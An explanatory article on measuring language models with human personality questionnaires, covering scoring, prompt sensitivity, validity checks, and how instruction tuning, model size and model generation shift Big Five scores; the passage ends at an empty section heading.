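# Personality questionnaires given to language models: what the profiles show and what they measure

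## What are these questionnaires, and how does a language model take one?

In a personality questionnaire, a person rates how well short statements, such as "is talkative" or "is a reliable worker", describe them. Psychologists combine the ratings into scores for a few broad traits. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and reported the results as personality profiles. Researchers disagree about whether the profiles reflect a trait of the model, a habit in how it answers, a self-description that its developer trained into it, or a character that it simulates. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Large language model psychometrics*. They use words like "personality" to mean systematic patterns in a model's answers and make no claim about an inner state.

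### Where the Big Five come from

Most of this work uses the Big Five, five broad dimensions of human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is the tendency to report worry, low mood and sensitivity to stress. Some questionnaires reverse the scale and label it emotional stability.

Researchers derived these five traits from the dictionary rather than from a theory, on the assumption that people will have a word for any difference between them that matters in daily life. John, Naumann and Soto (2008) trace the history in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms for describing people from an unabridged English dictionary. Raymond Cattell started with 4,500 of them and cut these to 35 variables, mainly because analyzing more was impractical with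 the computing methods of the 1940s.

The computation was factor analysis, which identifies ratings that rise and fall together across many people. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves assertive and energetic, one dimension can summarise all three ratings. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed eight samples of ratings on Cattell's variables and found five recurring factors. Lewis Goldberg found the same five in 1990 using 1,710 adjectives. With a shorter list of common adjectives, self-ratings and peer ratings produced nearly the same structure. Dutch researchers also found five factors, but their fifth was more about unconventionality than intellect.

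The Big Five summarise how people differ from one another. The way they were derived doesn't guarantee that other kinds of respondent, such as language models, differ along the same dimensions.

### The main inventories

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, each a single statement, and takes a person five to ten minutes. According to Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, the BFI's developers had expert judges pick adjectives that clearly belonged to one of the five dimensions, refined the list by analyzing observers' ratings, and then expanded adjectives into short phrases such as "is relaxed, handles stress well". Soto and John's revision, the BFI-2, has 60 items and divides each dimension into three narrower facets.

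The other family comes from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of items. Its IPIP-NEO is an open counterpart to the older Revised NEO Personality Inventory, and its long form has 300 items. NovoPsych, a vendor of psychological tests, describes a 120-item version from 2014 whose facet scales were on average slightly more reliable than the long form's. Researchers who test models also use a 50-item set from the same pool. Public items are convenient, but they probably appear in the models' training text, along with discussions of what each one measures. Ye and colleagues list this contamination as a threat to any result.

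### From ratings to a score

People usually rate an item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Agreement with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. Before averaging the ratings, the researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed rating from 6, so that a 5 becomes a 1.

| Item | Keying | Raw rating | Scored rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worries a lot | forward | 2 | 2 |
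| Gets nervous easily | forward | 1 | 1 |
| Is relaxed, handles stress well | reverse | 5 | 1 |
| Stays calm in a crisis | reverse | 4 | 2 |

The scale mean is (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.5. Without the reversal, it would be 3.0, the scale's midpoint.

A mean of 1.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how people score. Researchers therefore use human norms, which are the average and spread of scores in a reference sample. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page, for example, gives figures from representative samples of US adults. Suppose the norm for the invented scale is a mean of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.75. The score is then (1.5 − 3.0) / 0.75 = −2 human standard deviations from the average person, and if scores follow a bell curve, only about two people in a hundred score that low. This unit makes it easier to compare shifts across questionnaires, but it measures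 how much people differ from each other, not how much a single model's score varies from one run to the next.

Reverse-keyed items also guard against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Four of the original BFI's scales have five forward-keyed items and three or four reverse-keyed ones, but the openness scale has eight forward and only two reverse. A respondent who answered 4 to every item without reading any of them would therefore score 3.6 on openness. Soto and John balanced the forward- and reverse-keyed items in each BFI-2 scale, so the same respondent would score 3.0 on every scale.

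A scale should also hang together. Internal consistency is how strongly its items vary together, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha is 0 when the items are uncorrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances, and it is 1 when the items all vary identically. A high alpha is not always a good sign. Soto and John point out that acquiescence inflates alpha on unbalanced scales, because a tendency to agree regardless of content makes items keyed in the same direction correlate.

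Alpha needs many respondents who differ, and one model is one respondent at most. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated a population by giving each of 18 models the questionnaire 1,250 times, with varied instructions and one of 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") attached. The resulting alpha measures how coherently a model answers across 1,250 slightly different prompts, many of them with a different character sketch, and not how coherent its default answers are. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) treated each model as a single individual and measured how much its ratings varied within a scale. The small Llama3-8b's ratings varied about as much as people's do, while GPT-4's varied more, most of all on openness.

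### Base models and assistants

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the text in a large collection of books, articles and web pages. A model with only this training is called a base model. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between replies. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant.

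An assistant given a questionnaire item and five options will normally choose one, but a base model continues the text and may write the next item instead of answering.

### Putting the questions to an assistant

The researcher first turns the item into a prompt, the text that the model receives. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives a typical prompt for a ten-item version of the BFI. It opens with the question of how well the statements describe "your personality", continues with "I see myself as someone who" and the item, lists five phrases from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly", and ends with a warning that a response in any other words is invalid. For *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial and open models in April and June 2026. Their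 prompt also includes a rule for how an AI system should apply human-centred statements to itself.

These choices affect the answers a model gives. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) took five equivalent versions each of the instruction, the item, the answer symbols and the description of a character for the model to play, and ran every combination on 13 models. On the BFI, two equivalent prompts typically produced answers half a point to a full point apart on the five-point scale. Changing the instruction, or replacing 1–5 with A–E or Roman numerals, usually changed the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. Some of these differences will cancel out when a researcher averages the items in a scale. The models were also small (at most 14 billion parameters), and larger ones may be more consistent. When Shao and colleagues reworded their prompt, the scores of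 GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little. The scores of other models they tested changed more, though the two rounds were two months apart and updates to the models may explain part of the difference.

Next, the researcher decides how much of the questionnaire to show at once. A person sees the whole form, but many researchers give a model each item in a fresh context, a new conversation with none of the earlier questions or answers, so that neither the order of the items nor the model's previous replies can affect the next one. Shao and colleagues did this with seven questionnaires in two languages, which took 14,130 requests, not counting retries. Putting many items in one conversation takes fewer requests and is closer to how people take the test, but it can change the answers by making the test easier for the model to recognise.

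Researchers can let the model write an answer and pick out the option it names, or they can skip the writing and inspect the probabilities it assigns to the options. Suppose a model gives "3" a probability of 0.1, "4" a probability of 0.5 and "5" a probability of 0.4. Taking the most likely option, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, would give a score of 4, while taking the weighted average would give 4.3. Schwager and colleagues kept the whole distribution, which preserves the model's uncertainty.

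When researchers read a model's answer from its probabilities, some of the probability falls on tokens that are not answer options. This share was about 10 to 15 per cent in most of the models that Schwager and colleagues tested, more than 30 per cent in the two larger Ministral models, and under 2.2 per cent in the two larger Qwen3 models. Researchers usually discard it and rescale the rest. The probabilities may also differ from what the model would have written. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found an almost perfect match in OLMo-7B between option probabilities and 100 written answers to each question of an opinion survey, but Schwager and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models disagreed with their written answers. The match in OLMo-7B therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other models. The method also cannot be used when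 a company does not expose the probabilities, which is one reason Schwager and colleagues tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

When the model writes out its answers, they can vary by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so it repeats the same answers. Higher settings give less likely tokens a better chance of being picked. Li and colleagues used 0.5, while Shao and colleagues left each model at its provider's default and ran every questionnaire five times. Repeated runs with one prompt show how much a score varies by chance, but they cannot show whether the wording affects it, because the wording stays the same.

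Some models decline to answer, or reply that an item about feelings does not apply to an AI. Shao and colleagues submitted each such item up to five times and kept the first valid answer, but 13.3 per cent of items still had none. That share ranged from 1.9 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it was higher in English than in Chinese for every model. Models left 27 per cent of the emotional-stability items unanswered, but under 3.4 per cent of those on social dominance or sadistic impulses.

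Missing answers and retries both affect the scores. Shao and colleagues averaged the valid items that remained in each scale, so a model's emotional stability score may rest on the few statements it rated. A model that declined four times and answered on the fifth counts as having answered, though researchers would not normally treat a human respondent that way. The published rates therefore understate how often the models declined at first.

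### Getting an answer from a base model

Researchers can use the probability method for base models too. The model doesn't need to follow instructions, because the researcher only compares how likely "1", "2" and so on are as the next token. Serapio-García and colleagues used this method for both base and instruction-tuned models, which keeps the comparison between them fair. Its weakness is response bias. A base model may favour one end of the scale or one option whatever the item says, and the method will still produce a personality score.

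Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) dropped the rating scale in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*. They used each of 50 statements as the opening of a text and had the model continue it, repeating this 30 times at temperature 1. A second model then classified which end of each trait the continuation fitted and converted the result to a number from 1 to 5. In one run, GPT-2 continued "I don't talk a lot" with "I'm more of an introvert".

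That continuation agrees with the statement it follows, as expected from a model that is good at continuing text. In Karra and colleagues' study, text that GPT-2 wrote without any prompt had nearly the same trait scores as a sample of the kind of web text it learned from, with a distance of 0.05 on extraversion. When the questionnaire statements were the openings, the distance was 0.63. A good part of the profile obtained this way therefore comes from the questionnaire. A researcher who tests a base model by continuation and its instruction-tuned version by ratings has changed both the model and the test, and cannot tell which change affected the score.

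### What a score must do to count as a measurement

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the thing it is named after. A test must first be reliable, which means that a person should get about the same score next month, on an equivalent form, and on either half of the items. Some models do well on the simplest kind of reliability, which is consistency from one run to the next. Shao and colleagues trained a classifier on their questionnaire data and gave it answers from a run it had not seen. It picked the right model out of nine in more than 80 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 11 per cent. But a habit of choosing the number 4 would be just as repeatable, so reliability alone cannot show that a score is about personality.

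The answers must also have the expected factor structure, meaning that the items vary together in the five groups from which the dimensions came. Several studies in Ye and colleagues' review did not find this structure in models. A related check compares two questionnaires. Extraversion on the IPIP-NEO should correlate strongly with extraversion on the BFI and much less with other BFI dimensions, such as agreeableness. Serapio-García and colleagues required the two kinds of correlation to differ by at least 0.40 on average.

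Lastly, the score must predict something outside the questionnaire. For the BFI-2, Soto and John compared people's self-ratings with reports from peers who knew them. Serapio-García and colleagues compared their models' scores with 11 other psychological tests and looked for correlations at least as strong as those in people. The models filled in those tests too, so agreement shows only that their answers are consistent across questionnaires, not that they match behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues also note that a model can reliably rate itself as agreeable without behaving agreeably in other tasks.

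## How do instruction tuning and size change a model's profile?

Two models from different developers differ in training text, size and post-training, so a gap between their personality scores could have many causes. Comparisons within one model family are easier to interpret. A base model and its instruction-tuned version share an architecture and most of their training text, and differ mainly in post-training. Small and large models in the same family usually share a training recipe and differ mainly in size.

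Studies have found that instruction-tuned models tend to score higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than base models, but results conflict on the other three Big Five traits. The size of the shift is hard to state because it is unclear whether a base model's score describes anything.

### Six base models and their tuned versions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each took the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. For base models, the prompt for each item ended with "My rating is", so that a number was the natural continuation.

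Han and colleagues used three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation): an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". They ran each prompt three times at each of three temperatures, so each model gave 27 answers per item. The evidence about tuning still comes from only six pairs of small models.

To compare the groups, they fitted a logistic regression that estimates the odds that a set of trait scores came from a tuned model. Openness had a coefficient of 1.48 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.74 to 2.22), agreeableness 0.74 (0.03 to 1.44) and neuroticism −1.20 (−2.00 to −0.41). High openness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism were therefore signs of a tuned model, though agreeableness only just reached statistical significance. The coefficients for extraversion (−0.12) and conscientiousness (−0.61) were not statistically significant.

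Han and colleagues then read these coefficients as distances. They write that tuned models typically sit about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. That does not follow from the regression, which has this form:

log(odds of being tuned) = constant + 1.48 × openness + 0.74 × agreeableness − 1.20 × neuroticism + the terms for the other traits

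Trait scores are in standard deviations. If two sets of scores differ by one standard deviation in openness and match on every other trait, the odds that the higher one came from a tuned model are e^1.48, or about 4.4, times the odds for the lower one. The factor is about 2.1 for agreeableness and 0.3 for neuroticism. These factors measure how well a trait distinguishes the two groups once the other traits are known, not how far apart the group averages are.

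The coefficient and the distance in standard deviations can differ greatly. If every tuned model scored 3.6 on openness and every base model 3.5, openness would separate the groups perfectly and its coefficient would grow without limit, although the averages differed by only a tenth of a point. But the averages of two equally large groups can never be more than two overall standard deviations apart. Even in the simplest case, with one trait and bell curves of equal width in both groups, a coefficient of 1.48 would correspond to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations.

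The regression also cannot show that conscientiousness stayed the same. If tuning raised openness and conscientiousness together, the regression might attribute most of the difference to openness, because conscientiousness would add little further information. Han and colleagues found only modest overlap between the traits, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Their standard deviations describe the spread of scores among these models, not among people, so the coefficients cannot be compared with human norms.

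Han and colleagues' charts of the raw averages show tuned models scoring higher on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation and lower on neuroticism, which confirms the directions of the shift. The paper doesn't list the averages, so the size of the shift, in points on the five-point scale, has to come from the data released with it.

Tuned models also varied less. The difference in spread was statistically significant on five of the six scales, all but agreeableness (p = 0.54). Han and colleagues are inconsistent about its size, reporting a fall of 40.0 per cent for the Big Five and 45.1 per cent for self-regulation in their introduction, but 60 to 66 per cent across traits in a figure caption. Different statistics might explain part of this, since a 40 per cent fall in the standard deviation is a 64 per cent fall in the variance. But the caption refers to the median absolute deviation,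 not the variance, and the same conversion would turn 45.1 per cent into 70 per cent, outside the caption's range. It is safer to rely on the direction of the change than on either set of figures.

Finally, Han and colleagues tested whether the Big Five scores predicted self-regulation. In tuned models, all five did. Self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, which mostly matches findings in people. In base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness significantly predicted it. Tuned models may therefore have a more coherent profile, but the same pattern would appear if they tended to give the approved answer on every scale, and did so more strongly in some runs than in others. Elsewhere in the paper, they found that the scores rarely predicted what the models did in other tasks, so consistent answers are only weak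 evidence that a model has a coherent character.

### Score distributions before and after tuning

Serapio-García and colleagues found that scores from the base version of PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, hardly changed with their varied prompts. On each BFI scale, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile scores were identical, so at least half of the scores were the same even though the self-description in the prompt kept changing. Two instruction-tuned versions of the model produced scores closer to a bell curve.

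This seems to contradict Han and colleagues, whose base models varied more than the tuned ones, but the difference in method probably explains it. Han and colleagues sampled written answers at several temperatures, so a base model without a strong preference could give different answers on different runs. Serapio-García and colleagues took the most likely option every time. If a model gives "3" a probability of 0.21 and each other option slightly less than 0.20, that method records a 3 on every run, and the model looks consistent even though it has almost no preference.

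Base PaLM's answers to items on the same scale were also inconsistent. Cronbach's alpha on its IPIP-NEO scales ranged from 0.67 for agreeableness to −0.55 for conscientiousness. A negative alpha arises when items cancel each other out. If a new prompt makes a model choose higher numbers on every item, scores on the forward-keyed items rise, scores on the reverse-keyed items fall once the researcher has reversed them, and the total barely changes. In the tuned Flan-PaLM of the same size, alpha was at least 0.84 on every scale.

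A base model's scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI were also almost uncorrelated. The table gives the average correlation between matching scales of the two questionnaires, as reported by Serapio-García and colleagues.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
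| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The base versions of Llama 2 did not improve with a tenfold increase in size. Size helped only after post-training, and post-training did not always help much, for example with Mistral 7B.

The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral also had more desirable profiles than their base versions. On both questionnaires, they scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower on neuroticism.

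### Larger models of the same family

Flan-PaLM comes in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so it is a fairly good test of the effect of size. Its median BFI neuroticism fell from 2.75 in the smallest model to 2.38 in the largest. The scale has eight items, so this drop equals lowering three of the ratings by one point each. Median BFI agreeableness rose with size, from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89, and the other desirable traits rose too.

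The same models' IPIP-NEO scores moved much less. Median openness stayed close to 3.30 at every size, and only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably. If larger models were calmer in some general sense, neuroticism should have fallen on both questionnaires. The two questionnaires' scores had an average correlation of 0.90 in the largest model, but that shows only that prompts which raised a score on one tended to raise it on the other, and their average levels could still differ. The fall in neuroticism on the BFI may therefore have more to do with its items than with the trait.

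Results for other families are mixed. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the desirable traits rose with size on both questionnaires in only two comparisons: from Mistral 7B Instruct to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, and from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because Mixtral has a different architecture, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models. The tuned Llama 2 models, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, are a better comparison, and they did not show the same rise.

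Where scores do become more desirable with size, the reason could be that larger models understand the items better. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding also help a model emulate personality traits. Suppose a model rates itself at 2 on the neuroticism items it understands, and answers the other quarter at random, averaging 3. Its score would be 2.25, and would fall to 2 as its reading improved, without any change in character. This explanation fits Flan-PaLM's neuroticism scores poorly, because even the smallest model answered the IPIP-NEO neuroticism items consistently (alpha of 0.93). It is more plausible for openness, where the smallest model's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at less than 0.40.

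### What a test built from scenarios found

Rating scales work poorly for base models. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. TRAIT covers the Big Five and the dark triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), treating the dark triad as traits in the general population rather than as diagnoses.

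Lee and colleagues began with 71 items from the BFI and a short dark-triad questionnaire. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour and wrote five scenarios for each, drawing on a large database of common-sense situations. Every question has four options, two that suit a person high on the trait and two that suit a person low on it. Two psychology professionals judged which options were high and which were low for a sample of 200 and were right 97.5 per cent of the time. To score a model, the researchers took the probabilities it gave the four options and averaged them over two orderings of the options, which reduces the effect of any preference for a position. A model that chose at random would score 50 out of 100.

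The first comparison was between five tuned models and four base models. The tuned group scored higher on agreeableness (78.3 against 66.7) and conscientiousness (91.0 against 81.7), and lower on openness (56.3 against 67.8), extraversion (32.8 against 46.9) and the dark triad (9.3 against 27.0). The groups are badly matched, since one includes GPT-4 and the other the two-billion-parameter Gemma.

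A second comparison followed one base model, Llama 2 7B, through two stages of post-training. Supervised tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, produced Tulu 2 SFT. Preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two replies, then produced Tulu 2 DPO. Nearly all the change came during supervised tuning. Agreeableness rose by 22.9 points, while psychopathy fell by 49.8, narcissism by 37.7 and Machiavellianism by 35.4. Preference training changed no trait by more than 2.7 points.

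The directions of change in the Big Five differ between the three sets of results:

| Trait | Han and colleagues: BFI, six pairs | Serapio-García and colleagues: BFI and IPIP-NEO, Llama 2 and Mixtral | Lee and colleagues: TRAIT, Llama 2 7B to Tulu 2 SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | higher | higher | lower (−8.2) |
| Conscientiousness | not significant | higher | higher (+10.4) |
| Extraversion | not significant | higher | lower (−22.9) |
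| Agreeableness | higher | higher | higher (+22.9) |
| Neuroticism | lower | lower | lower (−16.5) |

The conflicting results on openness and extraversion may come from differences in the kind of question. On a rating scale, a model describes itself, and "curious" and "outgoing" are flattering words. In many TRAIT questions, the model gives advice instead. In one extraversion scenario, a user who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. The low-extraversion options are to walk alone or take up a quiet hobby, which a sensible adviser would also recommend. A tuned model may score low on extraversion here because it has learned to serve the user's stated goal.

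A tuned model that simply agreed with more statements than its base version would score higher on the BFI's openness scale, because agreement raises the score on most of the scale's items. Tests that ask the model to choose among four courses of action avoid this problem.

### Why do the scores shift?

One possibility is that much of the apparent shift comes from the base model's failure to answer. Suppose that a base model ignores the items and its ratings average m. The BFI neuroticism scale has five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, so its score will be

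(5m + 3(6 − m)) / 8.

This gives 2.75 if m is 2, 3.0 if m is 3, and 3.25 if m is 4. Whichever answer the model habitually gives, its score lands near the midpoint, so a tuned model that gives any definite description of itself will appear to have moved away from the midpoint. The negative alphas and near-zero correlations make this a serious concern for every base model that Serapio-García and colleagues tested, so a BFI score of 3 from such a model does not establish average neuroticism.

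Noise cannot explain why the tuned models were agreeable and calm in all three sets of results, though, since definite answers could just as well have been disagreeable or anxious. The TRAIT scores are also hard to reconcile with noise alone. Random answering would put a base model at 50, but the base models averaged 66.7 on agreeableness, 81.7 on conscientiousness and 27.0 on the dark triad. They already favoured the approved choice before any post-training, perhaps because sensible behaviour is the more common continuation in ordinary text, and the tuned models favoured it more strongly. Openness was closer to 50 in the tuned models than in the base models, the opposite of what the noise account predicts.

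A second explanation is that people who rate replies during post-training prefer warm, patient and even-tempered ones. Preference training would then make such replies more likely, and the model's self-description may follow. If so, the shift should appear during preference training, but in the Tulu models it had already happened by then. Tulu is only one small family, however, and its preference data may have been neutral. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to label text by trait and level, and found that high and low examples of each trait were almost evenly balanced in that dataset. Their result therefore shows little about preference data that favour a trait. *BIG5-CHAT*, a dataset of 100,000 dialogues that reflect how people express personality in text, suggests that such data can change a model's profile. Training on it, through supervised tuning or preference training, produced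 the intended BFI and IPIP-NEO profiles better than prompting did.

The third explanation is that supervised tuning teaches the model to write as a particular character. The example replies portray a helpful assistant who is considerate, careful and hard to upset, and a model that has learned to write as that character will also answer questionnaires that way. The timing in the Tulu models is consistent with this explanation. Lee and colleagues also note that the tuned profile resembles what people want from a good teaching assistant. In a plain-language summary of *The Personality Illusion* for the ICML conference, Han and colleagues describe the tuned models' self-descriptions as more socially desirable. An assistant character would explain this, but a habit of giving approved answers would explain it equally well.

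Lee and colleagues looked for the source of the change in the supervised data. For seven of the eight traits, the imbalance between high and low examples had the same sign as the change in the model's score. The exception was narcissism, which fell by 37.7 points despite having slightly more high examples. But the size of the imbalance did not match the size of the change. Openness had by far the largest imbalance (−31.07 on their index) and fell by only 8.2 points, while Machiavellianism was almost balanced (−0.01) and fell by 35.4. The classifier used to label the examples also named the correct trait only about 65 per cent of the time on IPIP-NEO items, which it had not seen in training. The data probably shape the profile, but a count of high and low examples is too crude to predict by how much.

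The second and third explanations overlap because example replies can also reflect raters' preferences. If an assistant that has already been through preference training wrote the examples, a new model can pick up those preferences by imitation before any rater sees its output. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to tune copies of one base model on sets of replies that are equally helpful but express different personalities, then apply the same preference training to each copy.

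## Do newer generations of models score differently from older ones?

Published scores do not show models becoming steadily more agreeable and less neurotic from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and its successors. Scores would drift this way if post-training, which developers change with every release, pushed models more strongly towards agreeable, calm self-descriptions over time. But the scores depend so much on how researchers gave the test that differences in method could hide a moderate drift.

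### Scores from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the 60-item version of HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. HEXACO's emotionality scale includes sentimentality and dependence on others, so it does not measure neuroticism. They put each item in its own prompt and collected 100 answers at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, plus one answer at zero. GPT-3's scores were close to an average person's. It scored 3.18 on agreeableness, compared with 3.23 for men and 3.38 for women in a community sample.

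In *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023), Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić gave seven models the BFI-2 and several other questionnaires, with the instruction "Pretend you are a human." They tested each model twice, five days apart, with GPT-3 tested in December 2022 and the other six in June 2024.

In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) tested five models on five questionnaires. They had GPT-4o reword the items so that models could not recall them from training, then presented the new versions in random order, ten at a time, with the temperature set to its lowest value.

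The table gives the average scores from all three studies on scales from 1 to 5, with Bodroža and colleagues' human norm for comparison.

| Model | Tested | Inventory and method | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | 2022 | HEXACO-60, one item per prompt | 3.59 | 3.54 | 3.51 | 3.18 | 3.05 (emotionality) |
| GPT-3 | Dec 2022 | BFI-2, "pretend you are a human" | 4.13 | 3.59 | 3.46 | 4.29 | 2.58 |
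| GPT-3.5 | June 2024 | same | 3.96 | 3.75 | 3.63 | 3.67 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4 | June 2024 | same | 3.71 | 3.67 | 3.25 | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4o | June 2024 | same | 4.17 | 4.21 | 3.67 | 4.30 | 3.04 |
| Gemini Pro | June 2024 | same | 3.42 | 3.96 | 2.75 | 4.17 | 2.71 |
| Llama 3 Sonar Large | June 2024 | same | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.59 | 4.33 | 2.50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | June 2024 | same | 4.04 | 4.13 | 3.17 | 4.25 | 2.67 |
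| People (internet sample) | – | BFI-2 | 3.92 | 3.43 | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4 | published 2025 | BFI, reworded, ten items at a time | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | published 2025 | same | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | published 2025 | same | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | published 2025 | same | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | published 2025 | same | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

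### Which comparisons are like for like?

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the best commercial series for comparing generations, because Bodroža and colleagues gave all three the same prompt on the same days. Agreeableness rose by 0.72 points, or 1.1 human standard deviations, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Neuroticism also rose, by 0.8 standard deviations, whereas a trend towards calmer models would have lowered it. GPT-3, which they had tested 18 months earlier, had already scored as high as GPT-4o on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism.

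The rise in agreeableness also depends on the questionnaire. In the same sessions, agreeableness on the 100-item HEXACO fell from 4.07 for GPT-4 to 3.69 for GPT-4o. HEXACO defines the trait more narrowly, emphasizing patience and forgiveness, so both results can be accurate. Together, however, they do not show a general increase in agreeableness.

The strongest evidence that scores drift between generations comes from Bhandari and colleagues, who tested Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in the same way. Both models have 8 billion parameters and come from the same developer.

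| Questionnaire | Agreeableness, Llama 3 → 3.1 | Neuroticism, Llama 3 → 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| BFI | 3.8 → 4.0 | 3.4 → 3.4 |
| Mini-IPIP (20 items) | 4.0 → 4.4 | 2.1 → 1.6 |
| IPIP-NEO (60 items) | 4.2 → 4.4 | 2.2 → 1.9 |
| Ten-Item Personality Inventory (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.8 → 6.6 | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| HEXACO | 2.9 → 3.2 | 3.1 → 3.6 (emotionality) |

Agreeableness rose on all five questionnaires. Neuroticism fell on three of the four that measure it and stayed level on the BFI. A drift across generations would produce this pattern, but these results come from one pair of small models released a few months apart.

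Llama 3.2 does not extend the series, because the version tested has only 3 billion parameters, and size alone can change a profile. GPT-4o mini is a poor stand-in for a successor to GPT-4, because OpenAI built it as a smaller, cheaper model. It scored almost the same as GPT-4 on agreeableness in three of the five questionnaires and slightly higher in the other two.

### How a change of method can look like a trend

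GPT-4's neuroticism score varies widely with the method used to measure it. Bodroža and colleagues put it at 2.33, and Bhandari and colleagues at 3.3 on the BFI and 2.2 on the IPIP-NEO. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), it was 2.87 when GPT-4 was given one question at a time and 2.02 when it was given twenty. These scores span 1.3 points, while the four OpenAI models in Bodroža and colleagues' study differ by at most 0.71. Comparing an older model's score from one paper with a newer model's from another could therefore show a trend in either direction.

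Showing more questions at once had the same effect on other companies' models, and the effect was stronger in the more recent ones. If a study presents the whole questionnaire at once, newer models could therefore score as more agreeable because they react more to the test, even if their answers to single questions have not changed.

In Bhandari and colleagues' study, all five models scored between 3.0 and 3.4 for neuroticism on the BFI, but between 1.8 and 2.5 on the IPIP-NEO. The BFI scores are oddly high by comparison, possibly because the researchers reworded the items. They accepted a new item if software rated it as similar enough to the original, but such software can rate "is relaxed" and "is not relaxed" as very similar. A few items with reversed meanings would move a low score towards the midpoint.

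Miotto and colleagues measured GPT-3's HEXACO agreeableness at 3.18, while Bodroža and colleagues got 4.47 in the same year, two human standard deviations higher. Bodroža and colleagues used the longer form of the questionnaire and told the model to pretend to be human. The two teams may also have tested different models, because OpenAI used the name DaVinci for both the original GPT-3 and later versions trained to follow instructions. If so, part of the gap comes from that difference in training.

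Schwager and colleagues found that scores on the same questionnaire differed by half a point to a full point between equivalent prompts, which is as large as most of the gaps between generations. Their models included the recent Gemma-4 family, and the larger ones were still sensitive to wording.

Newer models may also have learned more about the questionnaires, because they are trained on more recent text, which includes more discussion of the questionnaires and of how earlier models scored on them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether 21 models had memorised the questionnaire items, had learned how they are scored and could choose answers to reach a target score. It found strong contamination for the 44-item BFI.

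### Does a model get the same score twice?

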